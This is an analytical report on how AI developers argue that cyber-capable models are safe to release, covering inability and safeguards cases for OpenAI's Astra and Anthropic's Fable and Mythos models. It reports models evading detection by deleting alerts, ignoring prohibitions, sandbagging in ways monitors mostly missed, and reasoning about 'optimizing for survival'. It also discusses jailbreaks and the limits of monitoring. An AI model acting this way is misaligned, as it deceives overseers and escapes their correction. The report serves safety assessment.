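| Top claim | Below Amazon's critical threshold for hacking | Below OpenAI's High threshold, even after hostile training | Does not extend the frontier of hacking ability |
| Attack scenarios | Evasive malware and zero-days | A skilled attacker with $1 million or more for further training | A comparison with other models instead |
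| Test tasks | 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and tests by Amazon's security teams | Professional capture-the-flag tasks and five small ranges | Recently disclosed flaws in real software |
| Pass mark | Nova Pro's score | o3's score | The scores of closed models |
| Elicitation | One response per task, with content filters on | Refusals trained away, practice at hacking, a simple scaffold | Three attempts per task |
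| Result | No better than Nova Pro at the capture-the-flag tasks | Below o3, with no range completed unless it had hints | 81%, down from 90.5% with the security material |
| Outside tests of hacking | None reported | None reported | AISI, after release |
| Response if the claim fails | Amazon can restrict or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the files | Nobody can recall the files |
| Weakest step | Elicitation, because filters may have caused some of the failures | Elicitation, because attackers may build better agents | The threshold, because no level of ability counts as too dangerous |

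## What developers do when they cannot show inability

A developer whose model starts passing the tests needs a different argument for releasing it. OpenAI faced this twice in 2026, first at its High threshold and then at Critical, and published much of its reasoning.

### From High to Critical in seven months

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cyber ability. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a simple inability argument that had worked for earlier models. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or stay hidden. It tested for each skill, and earlier models fell short on at least one.

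GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios in OpenAI's simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged too inconsistent to be rated High. On the consistency test, which uses flawed web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and its predecessor 87%. That test has 34 tasks with three runs each, so the two models differed by only about three runs out of 102. If it decided the rating, that small difference determined whether the new model needed special safeguards.

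Passing the tests did not prove that the model had reached the High threshold, because the tests had no active defenders and less clutter than a real network. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence either way, but could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful when he called it the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

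OpenAI could still have argued inability from the tests the model failed. It reports that the model solved none of the long attacks in Irregular's CyScenarioBench and failed a scenario in which it had to avoid detection software. The second failure would have been poor evidence of inability, because the model had at first completed that scenario by finding a key in a log and using it to delete the alerts it had set off. It failed only after OpenAI closed this accidental route, and real networks contain similar mistakes.

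OpenAI released the model with safeguards instead. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations in two stages, and penalised accounts that kept asking for dangerous help. People who often used the most advanced hacking functions had to verify their identity.

Six months later, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it told the public the next day. OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also began to monitor every agent running on Astra, including during training. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and can call in security staff.

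OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued to hold back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted the main run on 28 August, but some smaller experiments were still on hold when it declared Astra Critical on 1 September.

The most direct evidence for that rating came from long tests on real software, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's account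 on a hardened operating system and found a way to take full control of the machine within 12 hours. Both attacks used previously unknown flaws.

The Critical definition requires "many" hardened systems, and one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many". OpenAI also had evidence from a new internal test made up almost entirely of zero-days, in which Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Still, OpenAI could have argued about the word "many" to avoid the rating, and it did not.

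OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it Critical. The release was less hasty than it looks, because OpenAI had already been strengthening the safeguards for weeks. But OpenAI published the system card on the day of the release, so outsiders could not examine the full evidence beforehand.

### A narrower claim about hardened targets

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Neither solved any challenge in Elite, the hardest group. Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

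That result does not rule out a narrower inability claim, that Astra cannot break into fully hardened targets by itself. If it were true, this claim would matter a great deal, because some of the systems whose failure would do the most harm are among the best protected.

The claim rests on few tests, since OpenAI says only seven of the 226 challenges were Elite. Even if those seven were a random sample of similar targets, a model that failed all of them might still be able to solve up to 35% of such targets, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35).

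OpenAI's own tests also suggest that Astra can do more than Irregular's result showed. In Irregular's browser challenge, Astra took control of a process inside the browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. In OpenAI's test, Astra attacked a browser's official release and got through the sandbox too. Irregular had tested without public internet access, whereas OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of helpers. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since neither company names its targets and Irregular does not define "fully hardened". But anyone who took Irregular's result as a limit on Astra's ability would have been wrong about at least one well-defended browser.

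Narrow claims can also go out of date quickly. In February, OpenAI could have said that GPT-5.3-Codex was unable to complete any of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench. By September, Astra had completed 9 of the 10 at least once.

So the claim about hardened targets is too weak to justify leaving out any safeguard. Irregular's results are more useful for deciding where to concentrate safeguards. On its short challenges about evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, while the gap between them in finding and exploiting flaws was much larger. This suggests that most of the added danger comes from Astra's skill at breaking in, and that defenders who can detect an intruder still have a reasonable chance. But Astra still evaded detection in about half of its attempts, so it doesn't lack that ability.

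### Keeping the ability away from attackers

Once a developer admits that its model can do serious harm, it has to argue that attackers will not be able to use that ability and that the model will not misuse it unprompted. OpenAI named both dangers when it declared Astra Critical.

The default version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Daybreak Blue, a version for vetted defenders, completed 92%. The difference comes entirely from safeguards, but someone who tested only the public version could easily conclude that the model lacks the skill. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which responded to 95% of advanced security requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%.

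*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, whose first author is Joshua Clymer, sets out a full argument of this kind for an imaginary developer. Tests have shown that the developer's model could help people cause large-scale harm, so an inability argument is no longer available. The top claim is that the model, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm. It rests on these claims:

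- The model could add that much harm only by helping novices along one known route.
- The safeguards make that help slow and difficult enough to get that the added harm stays below the limit, and the developer will correct any problem within a month.
- The safeguards will stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the model is available.

To support the second claim, the developer pays a red team, people who try to get past the safeguards in a controlled test. The team should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers it represents. The developer records how long the team takes to get the model's help with a set of harmful requests, then adds the time an attacker would lose with each account ban.

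It then estimates how many attackers would tolerate the delay. It calculates expected yearly losses in the usual way, except that the chance of success depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The model's contribution is the harm with the safeguarded model minus the harm with no model.

Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that would do $10 million of damage. Without AI, the attack takes 12 months of work, and only 2 of the 100 would persist that long. With an unprotected model it takes three months, and 20 would persist, so the model adds 18 successes and $180 million of harm. If safeguards add six months, the attack takes nine months and 5 people would persist, so the model adds three successes and $30 million of harm. A developer with a limit of $50 million could release the safeguarded model but not the unprotected one.

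The numbers in this example are invented and highly uncertain, and a real developer would have to get most of its own from expert opinion. But the calculation shows what the safeguards have to achieve. If someone found a way to cut the delay from six months to one month, the developer could redo the calculation and see whether the risk was still acceptable.

Some of the example's assumptions suit hacking badly. It covers novices with less than $30,000 and assumes that a serious attempt takes more than two weeks. In its simulation, risk exceeds the limit three months after the safeguards fail completely, so a month is enough time to respond. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours in total. If an attacker could get that kind of help, a developer that took a month to react would be far too late. The example leaves such fast harms as an open problem. OpenAI's list of attackers for Astra also includes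 well-resourced groups, who might accept months of delay as routine.

OpenAI's evidence for Astra's safeguards includes tests by four private companies. They looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer meant to block. The testers knew more about the safeguards than ordinary users do. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

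Like the evidence for inability, the conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried, and the public will have much longer to try than any tester.

### A capable model that acts unasked

An inability argument gives some protection against a model with bad intentions, because a model that can't hack can't do so on its own initiative. Once a developer acknowledges that its model can hack, it loses that protection and has to show that the model will behave well.

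When OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also never went after the forbidden targets in OpenAI's tests based on the Hugging Face incident. But in 17.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, in a set of mostly low-stakes tests, Astra ignored a warning that prohibited an action. In the simulated coding tasks, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test 8.8% of the time, compared with 0.75% in the original work. Some of its good behaviour might therefore depend on it believing that it is being tested.

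The second layer of protection is monitoring, which requires the developer to make a new inability claim, that the model can't misbehave without the monitor detecting it. OpenAI gave Astra difficult mathematics to do secretly during ordinary programming work. A monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions caught Astra every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra probably can't work through complex harmful plans undetected.

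OpenAI's evidence on sandbagging is much worse. It told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. AISI also found that Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The claim that a model cannot evade monitoring may therefore stop being true, as claims that models lack dangerous hacking ability did.

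Clymer and colleagues' example depends on similar claims. They dismiss some kinds of bad behaviour partly because their hypothetical model cannot cause large-scale harm by itself, and partly because language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first reason would be hard to use for a model that can attack hardened systems without help, and the second needs fresh evidence for each new model.

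### How the two arguments fail

| | Inability argument | Safeguards argument |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | The testers got the most out of the model, and the tasks resemble real attacks | The red team was as good as the attackers, vetted users are honest and keep their accounts secure, and the model does not evade its monitors |
| Usual way of failing | Gradually, as attackers get better tools and bigger budgets | Suddenly, when someone finds a reusable way past the safeguards |
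| Possible repair | Switch to another argument, or restrict the model | Fix the safeguard, or restrict the model |
| If someone steals the weights | It still holds, provided the tests covered what the thief could do with further training | It mostly fails, because the thief can run the model without monitors and train away its refusals |
| If the developer publishes the weights | It holds for as long as the safety margin lasts | It fails on the day of release |

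A safeguards argument is easier to repair than an inability argument, as events in the summer of 2026 show. Someone found a jailbreak for Fable 5, the public form of Anthropic's strongest model, and the US government responded with export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that both forms of the model had returned by 1 July. A new classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. If each attempt still had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. So Anthropic also has to ban users the classifier catches, or attackers could keep trying.

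Theft is the bigger weakness. The example by Clymer and colleagues assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. That may be reasonable for a model that is useful mainly to novices, but it is much less so for one that can find zero-days in browsers, because intelligence agencies would want such a model and some are very good at stealing. The safety case then also has to show that the weights are secure. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved versions, limits who can reach them and restricts outgoing network traffic. It does not state in its public summary how capable a thief these measures would stop, so outsiders can't judge this part of the argument.

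### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic first responded by limiting access. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for defensive work instead of making it generally available, because the model was much more capable than earlier models. With so few users, Anthropic could avoid having to show that its safeguards would withstand public use.

Anthropic began to rely on safeguards with its next model. It released the model as Mythos 5 and as Fable 5, a version for general use with added protections that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. It kept this arrangement in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply.

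Anthropic had grounds for a narrower inability claim about Claude Opus 5, released in July. It found the model well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting vulnerabilities, although the model had improved at finding them. Anthropic still gave it the same safeguards as Fable 5, apart from relaxing one rule about vulnerabilities in source code. This was sensible, since an attacker who already knows how to write exploits may only need help finding the flaw.

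Anthropic has had more trouble showing that its models will not misuse their abilities unprompted. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. The models ran without cyber safeguards, and in three of the incidents they had internet access because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic cited the incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

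Google's framework, which covers Google DeepMind's models, takes a slower route to safeguards, because an alert first leads to a further assessment. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's three warning tests, OpenAI applied the High safeguards immediately. Under its own rules, Google could keep relying on an inability argument for a model in the same position if it judged the model to be far from the threshold. That avoids unnecessary safeguards on harmless models, but it relies heavily on the company's judgement when inability is hardest to assess.

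### Where inability is still a usable argument

OpenAI made a new inability argument three weeks after it declared Astra Critical. On 22 September it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it treated as High but below Critical.

| Test | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in browser engines (SEC-Bench Pro) | 34.2% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| Exploiting known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 43.4% | 81.7% | 100% |
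| Exploiting flaws from June to August 2026 | 0% | 5.5% | 31.5% |
| Targets broken in the internal zero-day test | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

OpenAI's argument rests mainly on a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already placed below Critical. GPT-6 Sol did about as well as that model, and Luna did worse. The low scores on recent flaws are the best evidence, since the models could not have memorised the answers. But OpenAI cites only automated tests for these two models, and it does not report giving either of them the long tests, with 64 helpers, that produced the clearest evidence against Astra. One success in 22 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 23%. The conclusion that the models fall below Critical is probably right for Luna and a little less certain for GPT-6 Sol.

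Even this argument applies only to the upper threshold. OpenAI treats Luna, its fastest and cheapest GPT-6 model, as High, so it could not have used inability to justify releasing any of the three GPT-6 models without cyber safeguards. A general claim of inability would be false for Astra, Mythos 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Developers can still use the full argument for small or older models that fail simple tasks at every stage of an attack, even after a serious attempt to train them to do better. These models' low scores are also easier to trust, because a weak model is less likely to be able to hide its ability. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is a bigger concern with stronger models. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology, even when nobody had given it a goal. In some cases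 it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its release.

Developers of open-weight models need the inability argument most, because anyone with the files can remove the safeguards. If a developer finds before release that such a model is dangerous, it can keep the weights private and offer the model through an interface, where it can monitor use. To release the weights anyway, it has to argue that attackers already have something as good, or that the model will help defenders enough to make up for the harm. Clymer and colleagues mention this last argument but leave it out of their example. A developer who relied on it would need evidence that defenders fix their systems faster than attackers can use the model to break into them.
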